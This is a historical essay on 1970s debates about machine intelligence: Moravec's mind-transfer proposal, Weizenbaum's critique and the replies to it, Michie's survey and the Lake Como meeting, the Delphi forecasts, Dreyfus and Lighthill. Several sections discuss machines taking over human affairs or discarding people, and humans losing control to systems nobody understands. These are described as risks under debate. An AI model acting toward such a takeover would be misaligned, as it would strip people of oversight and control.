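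The promise of preservation is also weak. *Today's Computers* says the machine society "probably should" keep the information for its own benefit, while the companion essay says it "certainly" will but gives no new argument. The machines might well keep it, since storage would take few resources. But a society that had discarded people to grow faster would have the same reason not to bring them back to life. Some of what people consider important, such as watching their own grandchildren grow up, cannot be preserved as a record.

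### Mind transfer

Moravec offered an alternative to "the egomaniacs among us" who wanted to live on in person. He rejected genetic engineering, since improved humans would still be made of protein, which is stable only in a narrow range of temperatures. Putting a living brain into an artificial body would leave its intelligence as limited as before. He proposed instead to move the mind itself into a computer while its owner stayed awake:

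1. A surgeon, probably a machine, opens the skull under local anaesthetic and scans a clump of about 100 neurons.
2. The surgeon writes a program that imitates the clump and runs it on a computer beside the patient, with fine wires supplying the same signals that the neurons receive.
3. Tiny relays allow the patient to switch between the neurons and the program by pressing a button. There should be no noticeable difference.
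4. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection to the program permanent and removes the neurons.
5. The surgeon repeats this until the whole brain has gone, and then replaces the body.

The patient would never lose consciousness or even a train of thought. Afterwards, the patient could think a thousand times faster, travel by radio, and keep copies in case of an accident.

Moravec said the procedure was meant only to suggest what might be possible, but by his own numbers it was far beyond the machines he expected. A brain of 40 billion neurons contains 400 million such clumps. At one a second, the operation would take more than twelve years. To finish in a day, the surgeon would have to replace over 4,600 a second, too many for anyone to test with a button. His human-equivalent computer would also have had about a trillion bits of bulk storage, or 25 bits per neuron. It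 takes 36 bits to specify one neuron out of 40 billion, so without clever compression the computer could not have recorded even one connection per neuron. Copying a particular brain is much harder than building a machine that matches human abilities, which doesn't require such a copy.

The button is meant to reassure the patient, but it cannot detect a loss of consciousness. If the program sends exactly the signals that the neurons would have sent, the patient will say that everything feels normal whether or not anything has changed. The test therefore cannot settle whether consciousness depends only on the pattern of signals or also requires living tissue. Replacing the brain gradually makes it hard to say at which clump a person would cease to exist, but this does not show that the person survives, since a child also becomes an adult without a clear moment of change.

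Moravec imagined a copy of a mind being radioed to the Moon while the original stayed active, and he accepted that this would create two versions of the same person with different memories. If one of them dies, the survivor's existence may comfort the relatives, but it does not obviously help the one dying. He proposed that the two versions could later merge their memories, and that different people could do the same.

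Merging undermines the purpose of the operation, because people who had it to avoid being replaced would still eventually lose themselves. Moravec reasoned that no one could carry all the world's knowledge, so people would constantly swap their own memories and skills for better ones from others. The result would be a "gradual erosion of individuality" and a powerful communal mind, which might also absorb dolphins, elephants and giant squid. In the 1978 version, people mostly remember other people's experiences, and "the very concept of you will become fuzzy".

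## Weizenbaum's attack on these visions and the replies to it

Moravec treated a mind as a pattern that a computer could run in place of the neurons. Joseph Weizenbaum, a professor of computer science at MIT, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that describing people in such terms harmed them, whether or not anyone ever built the computer. He also thought some of his colleagues' claims were false, but the harm was his main objection.

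### ELIZA and its users

Weizenbaum fled Nazi Germany with his parents in 1936 and settled in Detroit, according to The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* He helped General Electric develop a computer system for the Bank of America's deposit accounts and later moved to MIT, where between 1964 and 1966 he wrote ELIZA, a program that could hold a typed conversation in English. In the introduction to his book, reprinted in the magazine Computers and People (1976), he explained how people's reactions to ELIZA led him to write the book.

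ELIZA combined a program that analysed sentences with a script, a set of rules for talking about one subject, such as cooking eggs. Weizenbaum's first script, DOCTOR, parodied psychotherapists of Carl Rogers's school, who draw patients out by repeating their statements back to them. When a young woman typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, the program swapped the pronouns and returned the sentence. When she mentioned her mother, it asked for more about her family. Angus (1979) pointed out in *Wisdom and Machines* that Weizenbaum chose this kind of therapy because the patient supplies the context and the program needs no store of facts about the world.

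Some psychiatrists took the parody seriously. Kenneth Colby, the Stanford psychoanalyst whose simulated patient appears in the Life article, wrote with colleagues that a computer system might one day treat several hundred patients an hour. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined rows of computer therapy booths, like telephone booths, where people could talk for a few dollars a session. Weizenbaum had assumed that therapists help patients partly by recognising the patients' troubles from their own experience. He wondered what psychiatrists thought they were doing with patients if they believed that such a simple program had captured any part of that work.

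Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. When he suggested recording people's conversations with it overnight, they accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts. He concluded that even brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

That conclusion goes beyond Weizenbaum's evidence, because he had anecdotes but no survey of what users believed. People who write diaries also want privacy, and they know that the diary is not listening. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, in the later of two versions of his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, asked whether users were really confused, or whether many of them found the exercise useful while "well knowing that they are at best talking to themselves".

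Many people also took ELIZA as proof that computers could understand language in general, although Weizenbaum's paper had argued that no general solution was possible. This reaction is the most relevant to the predictions of the 1970s. Weizenbaum inferred from it that even educated audiences will greatly overestimate a technology they do not understand, and that the public will then make bad decisions about it. If he was right, an exaggerated forecast in a picture magazine can cause harm long before the predicted date.

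### The claims he objected to

Weizenbaum had already rebuked his colleagues in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), published in *Science* eighteen months after *Life* printed Minsky's forecast. He wrote that most of the harm computers could do came from the properties people attributed to them. Artificial intelligence had only coughed, he wrote, and the public was already eager to believe that the cough had exposed man's whole nature as clockwork. He argued that because laypeople had little to go on except "propaganda emanating from the computer community and amplified by the press", computer professionals had a duty to be modest in their claims.

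One of his examples was the phrase "the brain is merely a meat machine", which he credited to an unnamed "esteemed" colleague. The New Republic attributes it to Minsky, although others at MIT also used it. Weizenbaum's other main example was Herbert Simon's 1969 claim that a man, "viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple". Simon believed that most of the apparent complexity of people's behaviour reflects the complexity of their surroundings. He had said the same of an ant. In Partisan Review, Weizenbaum (1975) cited the ant as a case of science deliberately distorting reality and then accepting the distortion as a complete account.

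Weizenbaum argued that anyone who explains the whole person by a few simple laws has ruled out understanding that person as an autonomous being with deeply held values. "How does one insult a machine?" he asked. This does not refute Simon, because his hypothesis could be true and still wound people's pride. Weizenbaum himself cited Galileo, Darwin and Freud as thinkers whose discoveries had wounded it. His objection works better as a point about scope. A theory that leaves out what people value might predict quite well how they solve a puzzle but would be a poor guide to how anyone should treat them.

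In the book, Weizenbaum quoted Colby and Sagan on computer therapy. He again criticised the psychologist B. F. Skinner, as he had in the 1972 article, disputing Skinner's view that human values are illusory. He also quoted much older material. Lederberg complained of quotations from twenty years earlier and recalled promises about what machines would do "within the visible future", almost the exact words Simon and Newell had used before an audience in 1957. Many of the claims Weizenbaum attacked were therefore older than Minsky's interview with Darrach.

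Weizenbaum called the researchers who made such claims the "artificial intelligentsia". An intelligentsia is a class of intellectuals who interpret the world for everyone else, so he was accusing AI researchers of taking on that role without the wisdom for it. The historian Zachary Loeb sees some respect in the name as well as derision. Weizenbaum applied some of his criticisms to himself. He wrote in the introduction that he discussed research proposals to the Department of "Defense" with his colleagues and was sometimes frightened by what "we lead ourselves to propose".

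### Losing control to ordinary programs

The most practical part of Weizenbaum's case concerns programs without general intelligence. In the 1972 article he wrote that Dendral, Lederberg and Feigenbaum's chemistry program, and Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics, both rested on explicit theories. Apart from programming errors, a user who rejected one of Mathlab's results was disagreeing with the mathematics. But many programs that governments and armies relied on had no such theory, he argued. Teams had patched them together over years, and most of the original programmers had left by the time the programs came into use. His examples included the Pentagon's war games and the systems that selected targets in Vietnam.

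Weizenbaum thought that, as a result, officials were making decisions by rules that nobody explicitly knew and nobody could safely change, because altering a program that no one understands is likely to break it. He cited the operating systems of certain large computers as proof that the problem had already arrived. Nobody liked them, but too many people depended on them to get rid of them. With military systems, he added, responsibility had "altogether evaporated", since no person answered for the machine's output.

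This resembles the argument that Darrach took from Minsky, but it does not need a machine as intelligent as a person. It only requires people to depend on programs they do not understand, and Weizenbaum gave actual examples of such programs, which Darrach had barely done. However, the examples show a milder problem than permanent loss of control. A company can replace an unpopular operating system, though doing so is expensive. Officials who obey a program they do not understand are also still responsible, because they chose to obey it. Weizenbaum would have agreed, since he wrote that they had abdicated while keeping up the illusion that they were in charge.

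He also feared that computers would stop culture from changing, which counts against Moravec's promise that machines would preserve it. Because people die, each generation has to learn its culture afresh, and it drops some of it and changes the rest. Weizenbaum thought a computer system that could only grow, and that no one could abandon, might end this process and permanently fix what counted as a fact. If so, a perfect archive kept by machines would stop people from rethinking the ideas it preserved.

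### An alien intelligence with no upper bound

Weizenbaum saw "no way to put a bound" on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain, though many readers took him to be saying that computers could never be very intelligent. *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976), his reply to McCarthy's review of the book, cites this statement from page 210. On page 213 he adds that a computer's intelligence must always remain alien with respect to "a certain range of human affairs", because the computer acquires its knowledge through its own experience of the world, which must differ from a human being's.

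In a passage from the book, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Joesph Weizenbaum*, Weizenbaum writes that no computer "can be made to confront genuine human problems in human terms". As Angus understood it, the reason is that human concerns are rooted in the body and in history. A computer could reach a decision on any subject, but without these concerns.

Weizenbaum also held that intelligence is relative to a frame of reference. If that is right, the idea of human equivalence is misleading, because it depends on a single scale with an ordinary person at some point on it. In his view, a computer might surpass every mechanic and still misjudge a quarrel between two colleagues, however fast it was.

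Weizenbaum's argument does not rule out an intelligence explosion. Designing computers probably does not require a human childhood, so a machine could be alien to human affairs and still design better machines. It could also gain control of people without understanding them. If Weizenbaum's premises are right, that prospect is worse, because the machine would not understand most of what the people it controlled cared about.

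His conclusion is about what people should do, and he stated it in a weaker and a stronger form. On page 227, which Angus quotes, he wrote that nobody yet knew how to make a computer wise, so people "ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". Someone who expects wise computers by 1990 could accept this. In the introduction he made the much stronger claim that, however intelligent machines become, there are some acts of thought that only people should attempt. Only the stronger form depends on the claim that machines must always be alien.

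An alien intelligence is not necessarily an unfit one. Judges who have never been poor sentence defendants who are, and childless doctors treat children. They make up for the experience they lack by listening and reading. Weizenbaum could answer that such a judge has still been a child, loved somebody and feared death, and that a defendant relies on this shared background. How much of it is needed surely varies by task, and the general argument gives no way to decide where to draw the line.

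Weizenbaum drew the line above all at using computers for psychotherapy. Lecture slides in the University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn't do* add law cases and battlefield planning to his list. He also wanted researchers to renounce any project that attacked life itself or replaced respect, understanding and love between people, and to avoid work with irreversible side effects that nobody could entirely foresee.

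### Instrumental reason

The book ends with a chapter called "Against the Imperialism of Instrumental Reason". Instrumental reason is reasoning about how to reach a goal already chosen. People can use it to find a cheaper or faster route, but not to judge whether the goal is worth reaching. Weizenbaum accepted its use but objected to treating it as the whole of reason, a mistake he thought modern societies had made long before computers.

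In the introduction he wrote that people who equate rationality with logic come to see every human dilemma as a puzzle that a clever enough analyst could solve. They treat wars as problems for professional problem-solvers, and a conflict between a government and its subjects as a failure of communication. He quoted the philosopher Hannah Arendt on the Pentagon's policy-makers, who in her view had relied on calculation when they should have used judgment.

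The University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason*, from the same lecture, retells one of his examples. Some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but did not feel strongly enough to oppose it on moral grounds. Instead, they proposed the widespread use of landmines, which would serve the same military purpose. Their reasoning could have been faultless, but they had accepted the goal and considered only how to achieve it.

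Angus, who admired the book, thought it left two gaps. Weizenbaum blamed the spread of instrumental reason on human decisions but did not explain why people made them. The Frankfurt School philosophers, whose work shaped Angus's approach, had at least hypothesized that people learn to think in abstract quantities by living in an economy where prices make unlike things comparable. Angus also asked what kind of judgement could replace calculation. Without an answer, a reader who accepts Weizenbaum's criticism still does not know how to reach a decision.

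### What Lederberg, Buchanan and Kuipers replied

On 19 March, Lederberg sent McCarthy the text of his review of Weizenbaum's book (Lederberg, 1976, *Weizenbaum book*). He had written it for The New York Times Book Review, which accepted it but, as far as he knew, did not print it. Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, had helped to create Dendral, so he was defending his own work.

He conceded that many researchers in the early 1950s had made "extravagant prophecies" about translating Russian, beating chess masters and taking over the higher functions of management and military command, and that these were "simply wrong". Computers had become a million times more powerful within a few years without gaining these abilities, and he concluded that nobody should make forecasts from new tools without insight into the tasks. The warning applies equally to the essay on computing power that Moravec dated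 less than two months later.

Lederberg objected to Weizenbaum "bludgeoning" colleagues with selected quotations from twenty years before, although he attributed this to enthusiasm rather than malice. He added that many well-informed people in the field had since become more critical. His complaint is fair if Weizenbaum used the old forecasts to show what researchers believed in 1976. It does not apply to everything Weizenbaum attacked, since Simon published his remark about the simplicity of man in 1969.

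Lederberg read Weizenbaum as prophesying that computers would never match human creative imagination to any significant degree, and called the arguments for this mainly assertions of faith. He was persuaded by one point, that compassion and judgement depend on the lifelong experience of having been human, "of having shared love". He thought it unlikely and undesirable that anyone would offer machines that experience, and concluded that many realms would remain uniquely human. This is very close to Weizenbaum's argument about an alien intelligence, so the two men disagreed less about machine intelligence than the tone of Lederberg's review suggests.

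Lederberg disagreed with Weizenbaum about whether the mind is beyond explanation. He thought a similar belief, that chemistry could never explain how cells reproduce, had delayed the discovery of the structure of DNA, which turned out to be remarkably simple. He also denied that a mechanical view of human beings leads to atrocities. He argued that those behind the worst tyrannies he could find in history, including Nazism, had firmly believed in a special vital force and had merely claimed more than their share of it for one people or creed.

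Yet in the later version of the review he moved towards Weizenbaum on one point, warning that handing moral decisions to machines out of laziness, or to "super-human abstractions" out of superstition, could "once again ignite the holocaust".

Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford who had also worked on Dendral, tried to put the argument in order. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, reduced it to three propositions:

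1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever in human experience no language can describe.
3. It is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

He thought the first proposition hard to apply, because people sometimes want to be treated as anonymous units, for example when they vote. The inference also has a gap, because a blood test ignores nearly everything about a patient, yet a doctor who uses one can still treat the patient as a whole person. The danger is that the doctor will base the decision on the test alone. Buchanan similarly proposed that a competent manager or physician should understand the basis of a program's decisions and be willing to overrule it. Programs would become safer if they could show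 their reasoning and answer questions about their assumptions.

Buchanan also thought Weizenbaum's rules for renouncing research were far too broad, since almost any interesting work on energy or communication has side effects that nobody can foresee. A passage on genetic engineering disturbed him most. In it, Weizenbaum asked why a scientist who refused to do dangerous research should have to explain the refusal. Buchanan replied that scientists who give no reasons leave the public and its legislators unable to make informed decisions. He preferred the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had raised the same concerns earlier and recommended dividing the work sensibly between people and computers.

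He did admit that the old claims "should have been more cautiously phrased". Researchers could have said that computers would simulate some aspects of human thought and complement human problem-solvers instead of replacing them. If they had always described their work this way, they would have had no reason to predict that machines would take humans' place.

Benjamin Kuipers, then a doctoral student at MIT and later a co-author of the history of Shakey, wrote a shorter comment, which appeared with contributions by McCarthy and Weizenbaum. He said that Weizenbaum's book raised important concerns but obscured them with "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations" against AI researchers. He thought the personal attacks distracted readers from the book's more valuable abstract points. He recommended an article in praise of technology from Harper's Magazine as a corrective.

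### McCarthy's review and Weizenbaum's answer

McCarthy was much more hostile. Weizenbaum answered him on 16 April 1976, addressing each of the five main points McCarthy had found in the book.

| McCarthy's reading of the book | Weizenbaum's answer |
|---|---|
| Computers cannot reason as powerfully as humans | He set no limit on their reasoning power, only on how human their intelligence could be |
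| People should not program computers to do certain tasks | This is a main point of the book |
| Science has led people to a wrong view of life | Any system of thought impoverishes people's view of life if they accept no other |
| Science is not the sole or even the main source of knowledge | People base few of the important actions in their lives on science |
| Certain people and institutions are bad | The people he criticised were often wrong but not bad; the Department of Defense was bad on the whole |

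McCarthy also repeatedly traced the book to "new left" politics, and he warned outsiders that a struggle over appointments at MIT lay behind it. Weizenbaum compared the first charge to calling an opponent a "commie" and called the second "bizarre and absurd". Neither charge would show that an argument in the book was mistaken. Weizenbaum had a stronger complaint that McCarthy had misstated his position. He said McCarthy had accused him of wanting to give up on any problem that researchers had not solved in twenty years, although he had written on page 198 that it would be wrong to argue from present ignorance that computers can never do something.

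McCarthy and Weizenbaum did disagree about computer therapy. McCarthy saw no objection to a computer therapist that cured people. Weizenbaum replied that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that a cure's harms matter too. He feared that patients who confided in a machine would come to see themselves as objects, which he could not regard as a cure in any full sense of the word.

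McCarthy challenged Weizenbaum to "Show me a way to knowledge besides science!" Weizenbaum asked how McCarthy knew who his own father was. The example shows that people know many things without doing science, but it is weaker evidence that some knowledge is beyond science, because a laboratory could test paternity. Weizenbaum had a stronger case on moral questions, for which he thought nobody needed an expert's guidance.

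In reply to the last of the five points, he wrote that some of the people on McCarthy's list "sometimes behave irresponsibly", especially when they speak to and write for lay audiences. He added that there appeared to be wide agreement on this within the AI community, which bears on how far the public predictions represented the field.

Weizenbaum was a party to the dispute, and he did not name the people or say who agreed with him. But he was writing to McCarthy, who knew the community as well as he did and could have contradicted him. Lederberg and Buchanan had both conceded that earlier claims went too far. Loeb found in Weizenbaum's letters that in March he had also told his friend Lewis Mumford, the social critic, that many colleagues thanked him for the book and shared concerns they had never voiced in public. Those colleagues may have been a friendly minority. The evidence suggests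 that a fair number of AI researchers disapproved of how some colleagues talked to the public, but it does not show that most of them did, or that they had Minsky's interview in mind.

### The anonymous memorandum

One of McCarthy's complaints concerned note 9 on page 286 of the book, which cites an internal memorandum without naming its author. Weizenbaum refused to name him, explaining that the man had let him quote the memorandum on condition that his name did not appear. Weizenbaum added that it was "not nice" of McCarthy to press him to break his word.

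McCarthy already knew that the memorandum was Fredkin's. The copy of the answer in Stanford's computer files ends with a message from him to Fredkin that calls it "your memo". McCarthy recalled Fredkin telling him a different story, that Weizenbaum had "simply announced" he would quote the memorandum without attribution. He asked Fredkin what he remembered, but the file contains no reply.

The identification is probably right, since McCarthy had discussed the matter with Fredkin. The question of permission remains open. Weizenbaum's account is first-hand, but he had a stake in the matter. Fredkin's account comes through McCarthy's memory, and Fredkin's own recollections were not always reliable. Neither Weizenbaum's answer nor McCarthy's message describes what the memorandum said or what Weizenbaum used it to prove, so neither adds to the evidence of what Fredkin thought about machines replacing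 people.

### Facts and values in the dispute

Better evidence could have settled some of the dispute. Researchers could have asked ELIZA's users whether they thought the program understood them, and tested whether programmers can make a large program explain its decisions well enough for a manager to overrule it, as Buchanan hoped. If programmers can do this, much of Weizenbaum's case against relying on such programs fails. Otherwise, Buchanan's competent manager is in the same position as the Pentagon officials in the 1972 article.

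The dispute over speech recognition concerned both its likely effects and how to weigh them. Weizenbaum expected large organisations to use it to listen to telephone calls. He cited a New York Times report of August 1975 that the National Security Agency was already using computers to sort nearly all the cable and telex traffic leaving the United States. He argued that only technical limits kept telephone calls out of the system. Lederberg agreed that the danger was real but pointed out that the same machines could free millions of office workers from typing up other people's words. Even if the two men had agreed on every likely effect, they could still have disagreed about whether freeing typists from this work was worth the loss of privacy.

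The argument about therapy depends even more on values. Lederberg wanted to know whether it worked and whether it was worth the cost, and he did not treat his own scepticism as a substitute for a trial. A successful trial would not have satisfied Weizenbaum, because he thought the treatment degraded the patients it helped. He also claimed that such patients would come to see themselves as objects, which a researcher could test.

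By May 1977 The New York Times had covered the dispute, under the headline "Experts Argue Whether Computers Could Reason, and if They Should". Weizenbaum told the paper that he had pronounced heresy. According to The New Republic, his colleagues once called him a "carbon-based chauvinist" and "a kind of racist" for his attitude to artificial beings that did not yet exist.

Defenders of succession used the word "chauvinism" in the same way, but the charge misses Weizenbaum's argument, which rested on machines' lack of a human history rather than on their materials. At a panel in Davos in 2008, two months before he died, he said of an artificial companion that "She was never a child" and had no history. His objection would not apply to a machine that had lived through a human childhood, though he did not believe such a machine could exist.

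Weizenbaum disagreed most sharply with Fredkin, though the two were addressing different questions. Fredkin thought restraint was useless because someone would build the machine anyway. In 1972 Weizenbaum had called the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" thoroughly immoral, and had insisted that each computer scientist can and must decide what to work on. Fredkin was predicting what would happen if some researchers refused, and his prediction could be correct, but Weizenbaum was talking about what a researcher is responsible for. A chemist who refuses to make nerve gas is not to blame if a rival makes it, even though the refusal may not make anyone safer.

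## What other researchers expected in the 1970s

Weizenbaum believed that many of his colleagues disapproved of how a few of them talked to the public, but his evidence was only letters and conversations. Donald Michie, who led research on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, had already gathered more systematic evidence in 1972, when he polled 67 computer scientists about when machines would match people and whether machines might take over. Most expected machines to match people decades later than the forecast printed in Life. But about half of those who answered the question about a takeover thought the risk was more than negligible.

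### Michie's poll

Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, an article for Nature, described the 67 respondents as British and American computer scientists "working in, or close to, the machine intelligence field". He did not explain how he had chosen them, how many others he had approached, or how many answered each question. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, could not establish in its summary, *Michie Survey*, whether Michie had run the poll himself. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, established from archives that he had. Michie used the questionnaire at a small conference in June 1972 and later sent it to the larger group.

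Michie asked how many years it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human, on a scale from five to fifty years. Respondents apparently had only five answers to choose from, according to Grace (2015) in *Michie and overoptimism*. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, reports that 27 per cent of respondents expected such a system within 20 years (by 1992, counting from 1972), 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50 years (after 2022). The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.

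The median respondent therefore chose the band that ended at 50 years. With so few choices, someone who expected the machine in 30 years had to round up or down, so the median is less exact than it looks. AI Impacts describes the respondents as roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50, so few of them can have picked five or ten years, the answers closest to Minsky's printed forecast.

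Michie wrote that about half of those who answered the question about machines taking over human affairs considered the risk of an "ultimate" takeover "negligible", most of the rest considered it "substantial", and a few voted for "overwhelming". He gave no percentages. If these were the only choices, someone who put the risk at one in twenty had to call it either negligible or substantial. "Ultimate" also set no deadline, so a person could worry about a takeover without expecting one for a century. Michie did not report whether the people who expected early success were the ones who worried.

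Most respondents also thought success would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy. Some of them probably saw a substantial risk of takeover too.

### The meeting on Lake Como

The June conference gives some idea of what a takeover meant to people in the field. Michie brought ten men together for five days at Villa Serbelloni, a Rockefeller Foundation property on Lake Como in Italy. All but one were computer scientists from universities or companies, including McCarthy. The other was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie wanted as a lay assessor. Michie gave them Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine and Weizenbaum's 1972 article to read.

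Cordell Green of Stanford wrote an outline of the discussion, which Powell found in the archives. The dangers Green listed include people losing freedom as they hand decisions to machines, and losing control because they cannot understand complex systems. He also warned that automated networks might run cities without regard for human values, political "megalomaniacs" might exploit the technology, and countries might compete ruthlessly to develop it.

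Michie developed the point about control in Nature. He expected that computer networks would run telephones, electricity, traffic, police, banking and hospitals, and would eventually plan and make decisions on their own. City dwellers could then depend on systems that nobody fully understood or controlled. He suggested auditing procedures for programs, and research on programs that could understand other programs. This is the Life article's argument about dependence, but published under a researcher's own name rather than reported by a journalist. Michie gives no date for a machine as intelligent as a person, and his argument does not depend on one.

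McCarthy told the meeting that it was "too early to speculate", and the group signed a conclusion in which they asked for more time and committed nobody to further work. Michie tried to hold another conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but could not find the money or the participants. Fredkin's complaint that he could not get colleagues to worry was therefore partly justified, since researchers were willing to list the dangers at a meeting in Italy but few would keep working on the problem.

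### A panel on future products

Four researchers in California, Oscar Firschein and Martin Fischler of Lockheed and Stephen Coles and Jay Tenenbaum of SRI, took a more practical approach. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973), they began by conceding that machines were "still remote" from an intelligence comparable in complexity to human thought. They asked experts when particular products would exist as prototypes and when they would be sold commercially, and whether their uses were possible and desirable. They presented the study at the field's main international conference in 1973, which devoted three sessions to funding, applications and impact, according to *Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence* (1973).

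They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and may then revise their own. The panel had 41 AI experts and the procedure ran to three rounds. The four researchers described it for engineers the next year in IEEE Spectrum. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1974), in *Intelligent machines are on the way*, gave these expected dates for the first prototypes:

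| Product | Prototype expected |
|---|---|
| Automatic identification of people by face, voice or fingerprints | Late 1970s |
| Order taker that understands speech | About 1980 |
| Medical diagnostician that takes data directly from patients | About 1980 |
| Factory robot with eye–hand coordination | About 1980 |
| Game player that can learn a new game as a person would | By 1980 |
| Robot tutor close to the level of a human teacher | Early 1980s |
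| System that monitors incoming data and draws its own inferences | Early 1980s |
| Typewriter that takes dictation at normal speed | Mid-1980s |
| Computer-controlled artificial organs | Mid-1980s |

In a separate workshop, the researchers asked engineers to imagine they were advising the board of an AI company. The engineers thought all these products were likely to be available within 15 years.

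These dates were bold. The panel expected a prototype tutor nearly as good as a teacher in about ten years, even though it would have to understand ordinary speech and work out what had confused a child. Experts who thought machines were far from human thought could still badly underestimate how hard a single task would be, though they did not expect one machine to do everything.

Firschein and colleagues mostly discussed social effects more immediate than succession. They mentioned lost jobs, decisions concentrated in fewer hands, complete dependence on machines for economic forecasts, and less contact between people who had machines for company. They also worried that a strong, fast and unpredictable robot could injure a child, and suggested a review board like those in medicine. They came closest to succession when they remarked that people would have to face "the question of their own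 uniqueness", which concerns the loss of human standing that Turing described rather than a loss of control.

### How much the samples prove

If Michie had drawn his 67 people at random and all of them had answered, the usual margin of error on the 27 per cent would be about 11 points. The share of the field that expected human equivalence within 20 years would probably be between 16 and 38 per cent. He gave no sign that he had drawn them at random, so the real uncertainty is larger.

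The most likely bias in Michie's sample, however, strengthens his main result. People who choose to work on machine intelligence tend to believe in it, and Michie, a leading advocate of the subject, presumably knew many of those he asked. One would expect such a group to favour early dates, yet nearly three quarters chose answers beyond 20 years. A fairer sample seems very unlikely to have made Minsky's printed dates look typical.

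The takeover result is less secure, because the same bias could have pushed answers in either direction. Believers in powerful machines may find a takeover easier to imagine, but they also have reasons to think their own work harmless. Unlike the panel on products, Michie's respondents are not known to have seen one another's reasons and reconsidered. That process does not guarantee better answers, however. Firschein and colleagues found that the panel's three rounds took an expert about five hours, that some who disliked the questions answered half-heartedly, and that real experts rated their own knowledge modestly while novices overrated theirs.

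Neither survey tracked how opinion changed over time, and Muehlhauser knows of no other survey of experts on human-level machines until 2005, so there are no comparable figures for 1979, when Fredkin's and Moravec's views were reaching the public. He concludes from histories of the field that few experts after about 1973 talked of human-level machines as possible in the medium term, because many had learned from the earlier disappointments.

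### Dreyfus on common sense

Some critics thought the whole programme was misconceived. Firschein and colleagues quoted one who compared AI researchers to a man who climbs a tree and believes he has solved part of the problem of getting to the Moon. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the fullest argument for this view in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), and Muehlhauser considers his criticism the most substantive of the early years.

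Dreyfus observed that work on translation, games and problem-solving repeatedly began with a striking success and then ran into unexpected difficulty. He thought the early successes came from choosing problems in which a programmer could list the relevant facts beforehand, while researchers took them as the start of continuous progress. A programmer can list those facts for checkers, where only the positions of the pieces matter, but in ordinary life almost anything might matter, and much of a person's intelligence consists in seeing what does.

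A programmer might try to give a machine rules for deciding which facts are relevant. But each rule applies only in some situations, so the machine needs another rule to recognise those situations, and then a rule for applying that one. Dreyfus argued that people escape this regress because they have bodies, needs and habits, and already find themselves in a situation where some things stand out, rather than starting with neutral facts. If he was right, adding facts and rules to a program would not gradually produce common sense.

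Researchers who disagreed with him supplied some of the best examples. Michie cited a pair of sentences by Terry Winograd, an MIT researcher who wrote a program that conversed in English. In both, city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration, either "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated revolution". Any reader can tell that "they" means the councilmen in the first sentence and the women in the second, but this takes an understanding of politics that nobody had written down. Michie also thought a trip to the tobacconist was harder to program than a trip to the Moon. Apollo's computer had to handle only a few equations, whereas someone walking to the shop may find the stairs blocked, the door locked or the weather changed.

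Firschein and colleagues described the same problem in programs that deduced facts from other facts. People usually get quicker at a subject as they learn more about it, but these programs took longer to prove anything as they were given more facts, because they could not exclude the irrelevant ones.

Dreyfus's regress argument shows that people cannot be consulting an explicit rule at every step, but a machine might also act sensibly without doing so, for instance after learning from many examples. Brains are physical systems, and they already work this way. His argument was therefore stronger against the method most laboratories were using than as a proof about machines in general. It also has no bearing on Weizenbaum's fear of dependence on ordinary programs.

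### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, reached a similar verdict. Britain's Science Research Council was getting more and more applications for AI grants and wanted an outsider's opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading and asking questions, finished in July 1972, and described his report as a highly personal view by a lay person. The council published it with comments by other scientists, including Michie, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

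He divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading printed characters. Category C used computers to study the brain and nervous system. He found some "rather respectable progress" in both, though less than people had hoped. Category B, which he called "Building Robots", was supposed to connect the other two and make AI a single subject. He found its results the most disappointing. According to the encyclopedia entry *Lighthill report*, he expected researchers to abandon Category B within 25 years.

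His chief technical explanation was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem grows. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking ahead ten moves, counting both sides, means examining 35¹⁰ lines of play, or nearly 3 million billion. A computer that checked a million a second would need some 87 years. A machine a million times as fast would finish in 46 minutes, but in 87 years it could search only about four moves further ahead. Skipping lines that cannot affect the choice can as much as double the depth, but the number of lines still multiplies with each further move.

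This is a problem for Moravec, whose solution was a machine about a million times as powerful. It is less of a problem for his argument about vision, because the work of filtering a picture grows only in proportion to the number of points in it. Faster computers could therefore improve a robot's vision long before they enabled it to plan in an open-ended world.

Michie's answer to the combinatorial explosion was to give programs knowledge, which lets them avoid most of the search. His best evidence was Dendral, the chemistry program from Stanford. One ether with 20 carbon atoms has 11,428,365 possible arrangements of its atoms. Dendral used its theory of chemistry and data from a mass spectrometer to cut these to 22,366, and one more fact from a different instrument left a single candidate.

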